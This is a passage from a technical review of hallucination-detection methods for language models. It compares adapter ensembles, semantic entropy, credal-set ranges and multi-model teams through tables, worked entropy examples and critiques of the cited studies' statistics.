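In that detector, the members write one answer together, so the entropies depend on its exact wording. A detector can instead have each member answer separately and compare what the answers mean. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, using five LoRA adapters on Llama 3 8B and five on Gemma 3 27B. The adapters for each model differed only in their random seeds.

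Each adapter writes one answer by choosing the most probable token at every step. A separate language model then sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each one implies the other. The score is the entropy over these groups, known as semantic entropy:

$$U = -\sum_c \hat p(c)\log \hat p(c),\qquad \hat p(c) = \frac{\sum_{m:\,y_m \in c} p(y_m \mid x, \theta_m)}{\sum_m p(y_m \mid x, \theta_m)}$$

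Here $y_m$ is the answer from adapter $m$ and $c$ is a group of answers with the same meaning. The score is zero if all five adapters give the same answer. If they split four to one and all five answers are equally probable, the score is 0.72 bits.

For comparison, Taparia and colleagues computed the same entropy in two ways that need only one model. In one, they had GPT-5-nano rephrase each question five times and collected an answer to each version. In the other, they drew five random answers to the original question. The table gives each score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA and on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

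| Dataset | Model | Five phrasings | Five adapters | Five random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On TriviaQA, disagreement between the adapters detected hallucinations no better than chance with either model, while both single-model scores were informative. The adapters were probably too similar, because they all started from the same predictions and trained for only one pass over the same data with a small learning rate of 0.00002. If the five adapters nearly always give the same answer, the disagreement score is zero for nearly every question, whether the answer is right or wrong and however much the adapters' confidence differs. Taparia and colleagues don't report how often the adapters' answers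 differed.

One of their examples suggests that more varied adapters might not have caught every error. They asked Gemma 3 27B for Walter Matthau's first film, and it consistently replied "The Gangster" instead of "The Kentuckian". A mistake the original model makes so consistently is likely to appear in every adapter trained on top of it.

The results also depend on how the researchers decided which answers were correct, and they give two different rules. In the main text, an answer is correct if it has a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.3, which measures how much of its word sequence it shares with the reference answer. In the appendix, the two answers must imply each other. Under the first rule, "The Gangster" would count as a correct match for "The Kentuckian", because the word "the" is half of each title and gives a score of 0.5. (This assumes that the calculation doesn't ignore common words.)

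This doesn't explain away the TriviaQA result, because the other two scores predicted the same labels reasonably well. The GSM8K result is more doubtful. Its calibration errors were between 0.81 and 0.93, which requires scores and labels at opposite extremes. Either the researchers marked most answers wrong while the scores were near zero, or they marked most right while the scores were near their maximum. Both would be surprising for a capable model on school mathematics.

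The formula for $\hat p(c)$ may also distort the entropy on GSM8K because it doesn't correct for length. Suppose two adapters reach different results, one in 100 tokens and the other in 200, and every token has probability 0.98. The shorter solution then has probability 0.133 and the longer one 0.018, so the shorter one gets 88% of the weight. The entropy is 0.52 bits instead of the 1 bit expected from an even split.

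### Adapters with different training recipes

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, deliberately made their five adapters differ. Each was trained on its own random resample of the training data, with its own seed. The adapters also varied in which of the model's matrices they changed, in rank (4, 8 or 16) and in step size (0.0001 to 0.0005). The idea is that the data don't determine which of these choices is right, so a trustworthy answer should stay the same under all of them.

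Instead of averaging the members' probabilities, Manchingal and colleagues keep the lowest and the highest probability that any member gives to each answer $a$:

$$\underline P(a) = \min_m p_m(a),\qquad \overline P(a) = \max_m p_m(a)$$

The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers it couldn't rule out. "Credal" in the title refers to a credal set, a set of probability distributions all considered plausible.

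Suppose three members give Paris probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and give Lyon 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The system returns only Paris because Paris's lowest probability, 0.6, is above Lyon's highest, 0.3. If the second member instead gives Paris 0.4 and Lyon 0.5, the ranges overlap and the system returns both cities, although Paris still has the higher average, 0.63 to 0.27. The system can return both cities even when every member ranks Paris first. This happens if one member gives Paris 0.4 and Lyon 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.45, because Paris's lowest probability, 0.4, is below Lyon's highest, 0.45.

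The score for detecting errors is one minus the lowest probability that any ensemble member gives the chosen answer. It rises when members disagree or have low confidence. Two members that each give (0.5, 0.5) produce a score of 0.5, while members that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) produce 0.9, even though the predictive entropy is the same in both cases.

Free text takes more work because nobody can list the possible answers in advance. The system extends several partial answers at once and tracks the probability each adapter gives to each one. It drops a partial answer if its highest probability across the adapters is below the lowest for some finished answer. It then uses each adapter to judge whether two finished answers mean the same thing, and merges them only if all five favour "yes".

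Some probability always belongs to answers the system never generated. Each adapter's unexplored probability counts towards the upper bound for every meaning. If an adapter gives Paris 0.6 and Lyon 0.25, the remaining 0.15 might all belong to other ways of saying Lyon, so its upper bound for Lyon is 0.40.

### How well the ranges detect errors

Manchingal and colleagues tested three models, and the table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers with one of them, Gemma-2-9B. CoQA consists of questions asked in a conversation about a passage. Laplace-LoRA is the Bayesian method that estimates a distribution around one trained adapter, here in a simple diagonal version.

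| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, entropy | 0.786 | 0.850 | 0.729 | 0.866 | 0.762 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.789 | 0.924 | 0.805 |
| Five adapters, predictive entropy | 0.806 | 0.847 | 0.777 | 0.944 | 0.834 |
| Five adapters, mutual information | 0.723 | 0.787 | 0.706 | 0.941 | 0.815 |
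| Five adapters, lowest probability | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.942 | 0.830 |

Unlike the comparison by Arteaga and colleagues, this one includes the entropy of a single model, the base model. The five adapters' predictive entropy did better than the base model's entropy on four of the five tests and was practically level on the fifth. But the base model had no fine-tuning, so the gain combines the effects of fine-tuning and of using several adapters. The base model's entropy was also evaluated on that model's own answers rather than the ensemble's. Laplace-LoRA, which needs only one trained adapter, matched or slightly beat the ensemble's predictive entropy on the three free-text tests and did worse on the two multiple-choice ones. Semantic entropy from repeated answers by the base model did worse than the ensemble's predictive entropy on all five.

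The three scores that use the same adapters give a cleaner comparison. Mutual information, which measures only disagreement, was worse than predictive entropy on every test. The adapters must therefore have been similarly unsure about many of the wrong answers. The lowest probability was best on two of the free-text tests, but on the two multiple-choice tests it did no better than predictive entropy.

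This pattern suggests that grouping answers by meaning matters more than using a range of probabilities. On free text, the lowest probability is for a whole answer in all its wordings, while Manchingal and colleagues measured the base model's entropy at the first token. If they also used the first token for the averaged adapters, these entropy scores would have reflected differences in how an answer begins. The advantage disappears on multiple-choice questions, where every score is computed from one token.

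The differences are also small for the size of the tests. Accuracies on the three free-text tests, measured after discarding the least certain fifth of the questions, are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that 200 questions remained out of about 250. With so few questions, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, although comparing scores on the same questions is somewhat more precise. On CoQA, the lowest probability gave an accuracy of 85.0% and predictive entropy gave 84.5%, a difference of one question.

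### Detecting corrupted inputs

In another test, Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passage or supporting fact with a wrong one. If there was no supporting text, they replaced the question instead. They again used Gemma-2-9B, and measured how well each score separated the corrupted inputs from the intact ones.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge |
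|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, entropy | 0.739 | 0.568 | 0.495 | 0.538 | 0.472 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.828 | 0.688 | 0.601 | 0.634 | 0.528 |
| Five adapters, predictive entropy | 0.830 | 0.683 | 0.693 | 0.766 | 0.742 |
| Five adapters, mutual information | 0.854 | 0.723 | 0.699 | 0.767 | 0.702 |
| Five adapters, lowest probability | 0.873 | 0.882 | 0.701 | 0.781 | 0.783 |

Using several adapters helped much more here than with ordinary errors. On the last three tests, the ensemble scored well above Laplace-LoRA, and the base model's entropy scored close to chance. Mutual information also beat predictive entropy on four of the five tests, though only narrowly on two of them. In translation, Malinin and Gales saw a similar reversal between detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar input.

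The results were less uniform with the other models. On corrupted inputs, mutual information beat the lowest probability with Qwen2.5-7B, and semantic entropy was slightly ahead of it on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B.

Detecting a corrupted input is different from detecting a hallucination, because a model may ignore a wrong supporting fact and answer correctly from what it learned in training. On OpenBookQA, corruption lowered the share of questions where the system committed to an answer from 87–92% to 65–71%, depending on the model, but those answers remained accurate. On CoQA, where the answer has to come from the passage, the share fell from 31–48% to 4–8%.

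Different recipes also caused disagreement unrelated to the facts. On TriviaQA with a passage, one adapter wrote its answers in lower case, like the reference answers, while the others capitalized them. The adapters therefore disagreed about the first token on nearly every question, and a rule applied to that token almost never committed. When the system compared meanings instead, it committed more often and with high accuracy.

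On TriviaQA without a passage, the ensemble's mutual information had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for semantic entropy over the five nearly identical adapters that Taparia and colleagues tested on the same dataset. Different training recipes may explain part of the difference, but the adapters in the higher-scoring ensemble also trained with steps 5 to 25 times as large, and their score used full probabilities instead of one answer from each adapter. Training five adapters with one recipe and five with different recipes on the same model, then scoring both sets the same way, would show how much the recipes contribute.

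On CoQA and on TriviaQA without a passage, the system committed to an answer on between a quarter and a half of the questions, and more than 90% of those answers were correct. The rule allows it to commit only when all five adapters rank the same answer first, so all five made each of the remaining errors. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can miss mistakes inherited from the shared model.

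## Disagreement from repeated sampling and from different models

Two ways to get disagreement require neither training nor an ensemble built from shared weights. One is to ask a single model the same question several times, and the other is to ask several unrelated models.

### What varies in each method

Repeated sampling varies only the random choice of tokens, so the weights are identical in every run. A BatchEnsemble or LoRA ensemble varies a small part of the weights. An ensemble of different models can vary everything, including training text, design and size.

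Answers sampled from one model reflect how that model spreads its probability, so their entropy estimates the model's uncertainty. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) therefore treats semantic entropy, the usual score for sampled answers, as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. That label is too narrow, as it is for mean member entropy, because the score also rises when the model hasn't learned the answer.

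Sampling one model repeatedly can't show what a model with different weights would have answered. If a model gives a false answer a probability of 0.99, all ten of ten samples will give that answer about 90% of the time. Even at a probability of 0.9, all ten will give it about 35% of the time.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Their method samples answers from a single model, groups answers that imply each other, and takes the entropy over the groups. Taparia and colleagues applied semantic entropy to answers from five adapters instead.

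Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times:

| Answer | Times given | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney" | 1 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

The three groups hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the answers, so the semantic entropy is

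$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 2.45 bits. The difference matters most when a model reliably gives the correct answer but varies the wording. Ten different wordings of "Canberra" have an entropy of 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers, but their semantic entropy is zero.

The grouping step can go wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about when a television service was launched. Some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly marked the answer as unreliable.

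Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, and 0.698 for P(True), the probability that a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. The models included LLaMA 2 and Falcon, which are several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

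Semantic entropy targets only the hallucinations that Farquhar and colleagues call "confabulations", wrong answers that are also arbitrary and change with the random draw. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one. They say the method is unsuited to errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training text.

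### When the same false answer comes back every time

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, measured part of this blind spot. They sampled ten answers to each SQuAD question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. All ten answers were identical for about 12% of the hallucinations.

One question was what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50. The model answered "Orange" in all nine printed samples, but the team wore white. Orange is the team's usual colour, so this was a reasonable guess.

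These answers have zero semantic entropy, so any threshold that flags them also flags every other answer. The 12% is an underestimate of the problem, because ten different wordings of the same false answer would also score zero.

### Fine-tuning a model to vary its answers

Li and colleagues tried to make such errors visible by changing the model. For each training question, they had a language model rewrite the correct answer in up to nine ways, and discarded the whole set if a check found that the meanings differed. They then fine-tuned on every version. For a question $x$ with $K$ versions $y_1, \dots, y_K$, training maximizes

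$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(y_k \mid x)$$

This is highest when the model gives each version a probability of $1/K$. With nine versions, the entropy over wordings would be 3.17 bits, but the semantic entropy would still be zero. Training therefore rewards variety in wording but not in meaning. The hope is that sampled answers will differ in meaning only when the model has not learned the answer.

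Their second method used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make one response more likely than another. The preferred response was a list of varied wordings, and the rejected one was a list of near-repetitions.

After fine-tuning on varied answers, the samples for the Broncos question included deep blue; black and gold; and crimson and gold. All were still wrong, but they no longer agreed. For a question whose answer is water, the samples varied in wording but mostly kept the same meaning.

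Li and colleagues tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. The table shows their average results.

| Training | Detection AUROC, all tests | Answer accuracy (%), all tests | Answer accuracy (%), TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 40.5 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.736 | 35.5 | 55.2 |
| Varied answers | 0.749 | 38.6 | 58.5 |
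| DPO | 0.746 | 41.0 | 65.8 |
| Varied answers, then DPO | 0.761 | 38.5 | 58.4 |

Combining the two methods gave the best detection but lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by more than six percentage points. DPO alone achieved about two-thirds of the improvement in AUROC with no loss of accuracy, which makes it the better trade-off. About half of the combined method's improvement also appeared after ordinary fine-tuning, so variety can't explain all of it. The reported accuracies are consistent with only 400 questions per test, which would give a single AUROC a standard error of about 0.03.

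Making the sampling more random did not give the same benefit. Temperature controls this randomness, and the main tests set it to 0.8. Raising it to 1.0 or 1.2 left the original models' average AUROC at 0.71 and 0.70, respectively. A higher temperature makes correct answers vary too, so it doesn't necessarily separate them better from false ones.

Each row of the table scores a different model's answers, and a model that makes more mistakes may make ones that are easier to detect. Li and colleagues also used the fine-tuned models' semantic entropy to predict errors in the original models' answers, and the results cast some doubt on the improvement. The average AUROC was 0.692, lower than the 0.712 the original models achieved with their own samples. Qwen2.5 improved on all three datasets, but Mistral and LLaMA3 got worse on five of their six tests. Li and colleagues describe this as effective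 transfer, which seems too favourable. Fine-tuning for variety may help to check the fine-tuned model's own answers, but there is little evidence that it helps to check the original model's.

Varied answers also make uncertainty estimates less reliable when a question has several good answers. When asked where hydrogen peroxide comes from in the body, LLaMA3 variously answered neutrophils, phagocytes and "certain cells". The semantic entropy was high even though the model's main answer was correct.

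### Teams of different models

When one model repeats a guess, a different model may give another answer. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 models, including versions of LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. The models with published sizes had 6 to 141 billion parameters.

Each team had a budget of 40 answers per question, divided equally among its models. The researchers pooled the answers, grouped them by meaning, took the largest group as the team's answer and used the entropy over groups as the warning score. For comparison, each model also answered alone with the full budget of 40.

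The team's entropy is the sum of its members' mean entropy and the mutual information, just as an ensemble's predictive entropy is. Suppose four models give ten answers each to the Broncos question. Three always answer "white" and one always answers "orange". Each model has a semantic entropy of zero, but the team's is 0.81 bits, all of it from disagreement between models. A majority vote also corrects the fourth model's answer.

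The tests covered school mathematics, graduate-level science, eight MMLU subjects and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The results depended heavily on which models were in the team. Till and colleagues estimated each model's ability from its accuracy on ten other MMLU subjects. In the table, a team is "similar" if the standard deviation of its models' estimated abilities is at most five points, and "strong" if their average is at least 70%.

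| Teams | Number tested | AUROC compared with the best member | Teams that beat their best member | AUROC compared with the median member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1,000 | −4.0% | 8% | +1.3% |
| Similar | 928 | +0.9% | 68% | +5.4% |
| Strong | 1,580 | +1.2% | 81% | +4.7% |
| Similar and strong | 586 | +1.8% | 92% | +5.6% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 1.8% would raise an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.764, which is a small improvement. But the best member is a demanding comparison, because the researchers identified it from the test results, and a user often would not know in advance which model was best. All the teams also came from the same 15 models, so the 586 results are far from independent.

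The sampling settings may have favoured the teams. Till and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens more likely. For example, it changes two tokens' probabilities from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.9 and 0.1. They also restricted each draw to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches 0.9. If the temperature is applied first, as it usually is, the second token can never appear. These settings make repeated samples from a single model more alike, although the models reasoned in writing before they answered, which gave the samples other places to diverge.

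### When a weak partner hurts

Adding a weak model to a strong one creates disagreement even on questions the strong model answers correctly. Suppose a strong model gives the correct option 20 times out of 20, and a weak one spreads 20 guesses evenly over four options. The correct option now has 25 of the 40 answers, and entropy rises from zero to 1.55 bits. Entropy would have risen by the same amount if the strong model had given the same wrong option 20 times, so the weak model's answers add noise without helping to distinguish the two cases.

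Till and colleagues paired two weaker models, MythoMax and Cohere's Command Light. The pair had an AUROC of 0.663, lower than the 0.690 of MythoMax alone, but a larger share of the pair's near-unanimous answers were correct. Two different models seldom produce exactly the same fabrication, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement among one model's samples. Such a pair could suit someone who wants a small set of highly reliable answers and is willing to reject many good ones.

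Weak partners harmed accuracy less. Even among randomly chosen teams, 66% answered more questions correctly than their best member, and in some cases adding a much weaker partner improved a strong model's accuracy and detection.

Strong models benefited more reliably from being combined. Till and colleagues suspect this is because weak models' wrong answers vary across samples, which semantic entropy already detects, while a strong model repeats the same plausible mistake. But they also cite evidence that stronger models increasingly make similar errors. If that continues, combining newer models may help less. An ensemble's majority can also override the one model that gets an obscure fact right.

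### Letting each model judge its own answer

Another way to use several models is to keep the answer from the model that is most confident in its own answer. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, tested this on models that answer questions about images, comparing 34 confidence measures in 24 ensembles on 20 datasets. The study covers answer selection rather than hallucination detection, but both require confidence to be lower on wrong answers.

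For most ensembles, at least one self-assessment measure gave better results than the best member alone. But the best measure depended on the ensemble, the dataset and the wording of the prompt. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, choosing between answers from Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-4.6V-Flash by confidence in the first token scored 65.0%, while Qwen alone scored 72.3% and GLM alone 62.5%.

Different models' confidence scores aren't on a common scale. If one model reports 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time, and another reports 80% and is right 80% of the time, choosing the more confident answer always picks the less accurate model's answer. Till and colleagues avoided this problem by counting answers by meaning, which gives every answer the same weight.

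Confidence scores from repeated runs of one model are on the same scale. Using a version of P(True) to choose among three runs of Qwen3.5-9B beat the best single run on all five datasets that Smith and Ferrie show in detail. On MMMU, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 70.0%. They recommend starting with several runs of one strong model and using a mixed ensemble only when the conditions of use are well understood.

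### Ensembles that combine scores

Some papers use "ensemble" to mean a set of uncertainty scores rather than a set of models. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, compute a weighted average of several scores for one model's answer, such as semantic entropy, token probability and the model's rating of its own answer. This method doesn't require a second version of the answering model.

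Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, replaced the average with small trained classifiers, such as logistic regression. They used two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 2.5 models on short questions, programming problems and longer texts. The combined score had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. Simple classifiers often needed only 100 to 200 labelled answers. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on a related one, the combined score still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings and lost at most 0.03 in AUROC.

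The paper chose the best single score using test results, which wouldn't be available in practice, but it also reported only the best of four ways of combining the scores. It didn't test transfer between unrelated subjects or from one model to another.

The type of score mattered. The table averages their results over 20 combinations of model and short-answer dataset.

| Scores available | AUROC of the best combination |
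|---|---|
| Token probabilities from one answer | 0.729 |
| Comparisons between sampled answers | 0.787 |
| All scores | 0.819 |

The best single score of any kind averaged 0.788. Chauhan and colleagues say that combinations using only the text of the answers are nearly as effective as the full set, but the averages for these combinations only match that of the best single score. The different types of score must therefore contain partly different information.

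If a model gives the same false answer in all ten samples, every score that compares the samples will indicate confidence, and combining those scores won't reveal the error. Only token probabilities and the model's self-assessment could still indicate uncertainty, and the model probably assigned high probabilities to an answer it gave ten times.

Arteaga and colleagues also train a classifier on uncertainty scores, but their scores come from an ensemble with shared weights. The two approaches can be combined, and adding such an ensemble's mutual information to the other scores would show whether disagreement between members contributes anything new. Chauhan and colleagues couldn't test this because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 have closed weights.

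### Comparisons with weight-sharing ensembles

Three detection studies, by Arteaga and colleagues, Taparia and colleagues, and Manchingal and colleagues, compared repeated sampling with ensembles whose members share weights, and their results conflict. None of the three tested an ensemble of different models. Till and colleagues did, but they didn't test one whose members share weights. Li and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune one model to vary its answers, but they didn't compare it with an ensemble of adapters.

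A fair comparison would use the same number of answers for every method, such as ten from one fine-tuned model, two from each of five adapters, and two from each of five different models. It would also group the answers by meaning in the same way and check the same proposed answer for every method. Questions on which the single model gives the same false answer ten times would be the most informative, because the adapters may have inherited the same error.

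## What better detection costs in accuracy, memory and speed

A hallucination detector can withhold a wrong answer but can't correct it, so the number of right answers that reach the user depends on the ensemble's accuracy as well as its detector.

### How well the Mistral-7B ensembles answered

Arteaga and colleagues tested their models on 5,000 questions from MMLU and 5,000 answerable questions from SQuAD.

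| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | SQuAD exact match (%) | SQuAD F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fine-tuned model | 56.3 | 85.1 | 92.1 |
| BatchEnsemble | 56.7 | 85.9 | 93.4 |
| BatchEnsemble with noise | 53.2 | 85.4 | 92.6 |
| LoRA ensemble | 44.6 | 68.4 | 84.4 |

They conclude that BatchEnsemble consistently outperformed the other models. But its leads over the single model, 0.4 percentage points on MMLU and 0.8 on exact match, could be due to chance, because with 5,000 questions the standard errors are about 0.7 and 0.5 points. The LoRA ensemble scored 11.7 points below the single model on MMLU and 16.7 points below on exact match, differences far too large to be due to chance. Its F1 score was only 7.7 points lower, which suggests that many of its answers overlapped with the reference answer but had extra or missing words.

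Some of the LoRA ensemble's lost accuracy on MMLU could also come from badly formatted answers rather than wrong choices. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B scored 0.0%, although random guessing would score 25%, so the scoring must have rejected answers because of their format.

BatchEnsemble didn't improve the negative log-likelihood on SQuAD, which was 1.39 for both the ensemble and the single model, and 1.40 with noise. If each member was as good as the single model, the members' spread (their average loss minus the ensemble's loss) was at most about 0.01.

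This evidence of low disagreement is weaker than it looks, because a loss of 1.39 is unexpectedly high. In nats, it corresponds to a typical token probability of only 0.25, yet the models' answers matched the reference exactly 85% of the time. One possible explanation is that the average also includes the passage and question tokens, which would hide differences between the answers.

The SQuAD scores also come from different models than the one with 97.8% detection accuracy on faithfulness. Arteaga and colleagues fine-tuned the models in the table only on answerable questions, whereas a third of the training questions for the faithfulness test were unanswerable. A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" may decline questions it could have answered, and these scores don't measure how often that happens.

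### A better detector that passes fewer right answers

On MMLU, the LoRA ensemble's detector was more accurate than BatchEnsemble's, at 73.9% compared with 68.0%. The share of wrong answers sets a baseline for each figure. A detector that called every BatchEnsemble answer correct would be right 56.7% of the time. The LoRA ensemble gave more wrong answers than right ones, so a detector that called all of its answers hallucinated would be right 55.4% of the time.

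BatchEnsemble's detector beat this kind of guessing by 11.3 points and the LoRA ensemble's detector beat it by 18.5, so base rates don't explain the LoRA ensemble's lead. But the LoRA ensemble produced fewer right answers for its detector to let through. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 questions if each detector were as likely to misjudge a right answer as a wrong one.

| | BatchEnsemble | LoRA ensemble |
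|---|---|---|
| Right answers before detection | 567 | 446 |
| Wrong answers before detection | 433 | 554 |
| Right answers passed | 386 | 330 |
| Wrong answers passed | 139 | 145 |
| Share of passed answers that are right | 73.6% | 69.5% |

BatchEnsemble would give the user 56 more right answers and 6 fewer wrong ones, despite its less accurate detector.

The paper gives no confusion matrix (a count of each kind of correct and mistaken decision), so the equal error rates are an assumption. An accuracy of 68% fixes only the total number of correct decisions, 680 in 1,000. BatchEnsemble's detector could reach that total by passing 500 right answers and 253 wrong ones, or 300 right and 53 wrong, but the LoRA ensemble could pass at most 446 right answers.

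The test of factual hallucinations may also have used fewer than 1,000 answers, because some reported accuracies, such as 63.87%, are impossible with that number. The figures fit 750 answers for three of the methods and 656 for BatchEnsemble with noise. The standard error would then be 1.6 to 1.8 points instead of about 1.5, and the LoRA ensemble's lead of 5.9 points would still be larger than chance would usually produce. If the researchers left out some answers before training the classifiers, the base rates in their test could also differ from those calculated here.

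The area under the precision-recall curve has a similar problem. The curve plots the share of flagged answers that are wrong against the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) notes that the area can rise either because detection has improved or because the model makes more errors. On MMLU, a detector that flagged answers at random would score about 0.43 for BatchEnsemble and 0.55 for the LoRA ensemble.

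AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate in this way, but a less accurate model can still get a higher AUROC. Suppose a model gives two right answers with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers with confidences of 0.8 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so AUROC is 0.75. If the model now gets the 0.6 question wrong with the same confidence, its accuracy halves but its AUROC rises to 1.

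*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that AUROC for error detection can't be compared directly between models, because each model makes different errors and so the detection task differs too. The comparison is valid if the labels are the same for every model. Manchingal and colleagues' corrupted-input test meets this condition, since whether an input is corrupted doesn't depend on the model.

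### Whether better detection requires worse answers

Work on image classifiers gives little reason to expect a general trade-off between accuracy and uncertainty estimation. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) compared 484 models and found a rank correlation of only 0.03 between accuracy and AUROC. The model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. The paper also discusses an artificial case in which AUROC rises as accuracy falls, but argues that a real change in a model's predictions would probably change its confidence too. These results suggest that a model can be good at both, though they don't make a comparison between two particular models fair.

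The LoRA ensemble probably lost accuracy because of how Arteaga and colleagues trained its adapters. Averaging predictions seldom makes an ensemble much worse than its members, so the members must have been weak. Wang and colleagues, whose method this baseline follows, found that ensembling usually raised accuracy but that strong weight decay often lowered it.

Arteaga and colleagues' baseline also combined the strong decay with adapters on all the model's modules, while the original method adapted only the query and value matrices (Arteaga and colleagues describe these as query and key matrices). For Mistral-7B, adapting all modules means about 21 million adapter weights per member, roughly six times as many as adapting the query and value matrices alone.

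The decay may also have been too strong. In the training runs they plotted, Wang and colleagues used a strength of 1,000 for the two parts of MMLU and 100 for the other datasets. Their MMLU training sets had only about 400 questions each, whereas Arteaga and colleagues trained on 40,000 and so had much less overfitting to prevent. If Arteaga and colleagues kept the MMLU setting, the decay may mainly have stopped the adapters from learning the task, including the required answer format.

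If a single adapter trained with the same decay on the same modules also scored about 45% on MMLU, the training recipe would be responsible for the loss of accuracy. Training an ensemble with ordinary decay would then show whether detection could stay as good without that loss.

Adding noise to BatchEnsemble lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.5 points without improving detection. Under the same assumption of equal error rates, the noisy ensemble would pass 356 right answers and 155 wrong ones per 1,000 questions, fewer right and more wrong than the ordinary BatchEnsemble.

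*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* reports a more favourable result. It argues that sampling tokens from one fixed model misses uncertainty about the model itself, and that including this uncertainty significantly improves detection. The paper adds noise while the model generates samples, whereas Arteaga and colleagues added it during training. The unaltered model can therefore still write the answer, and the noisy runs can be used just to check it.

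The same separation could work for ensembles. The single Mistral-7B model could answer the questions, and the LoRA ensemble could compute probabilities for each answer and supply the uncertainty score. Answer accuracy would stay at 56.3%, but detection might be worse because the ensemble would be detecting another model's errors. Li and colleagues saw a small drop in detection when they used fine-tuned models to check the original models' answers.

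### Memory

Zamyatin and colleagues say the promise of BatchEnsemble is to provide an ensemble's uncertainty estimates with barely more resources than one model needs. This is accurate for stored weights. Mistral-7B has about 7.24 billion parameters, which take 14.5 GB at two bytes each. The table gives the storage for four members or four samples, assuming that every weight matrix in the model's layers has scaling vectors or a rank-8 adapter.

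| Method | Weights to store | Fine-tuning | Processing the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate copies | 58 GB | Four full runs | Four times |
| BatchEnsemble | 14.5 GB + 0.02 GB | One run for all members | Four times |
| LoRA ensemble | 14.5 GB + 0.17 GB | Four adapter runs | Four times |
| Repeated sampling | 14.5 GB | One run, or none | Once, if the samples share it |

Arteaga and colleagues trained their four-member ensemble on a single A40, a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory. Four separate copies of the model wouldn't fit on it, even without training. Full fine-tuning of one copy wouldn't fit either, because the usual optimizer keeps two running averages for each number it trains. At four bytes per average, the averages for 7.24 billion numbers take 58 GB on top of the model itself.

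LoRA removes most of this optimizer memory because only the adapters need running averages. A LoRA ensemble saves the same memory if its adapters are trained one after another. Being able to train on one processor is therefore not a reason to choose BatchEnsemble over a LoRA ensemble.

Weight sharing doesn't reduce the memory needed for the text itself. To avoid recomputing earlier tokens, a language model stores a key vector and a value vector for every token in every layer. In Mistral-7B each of these vectors has 1,024 numbers, so one token takes

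$$2 \times 1{,}024 \times 32 \text{ layers} \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 131 \text{ kB}$$

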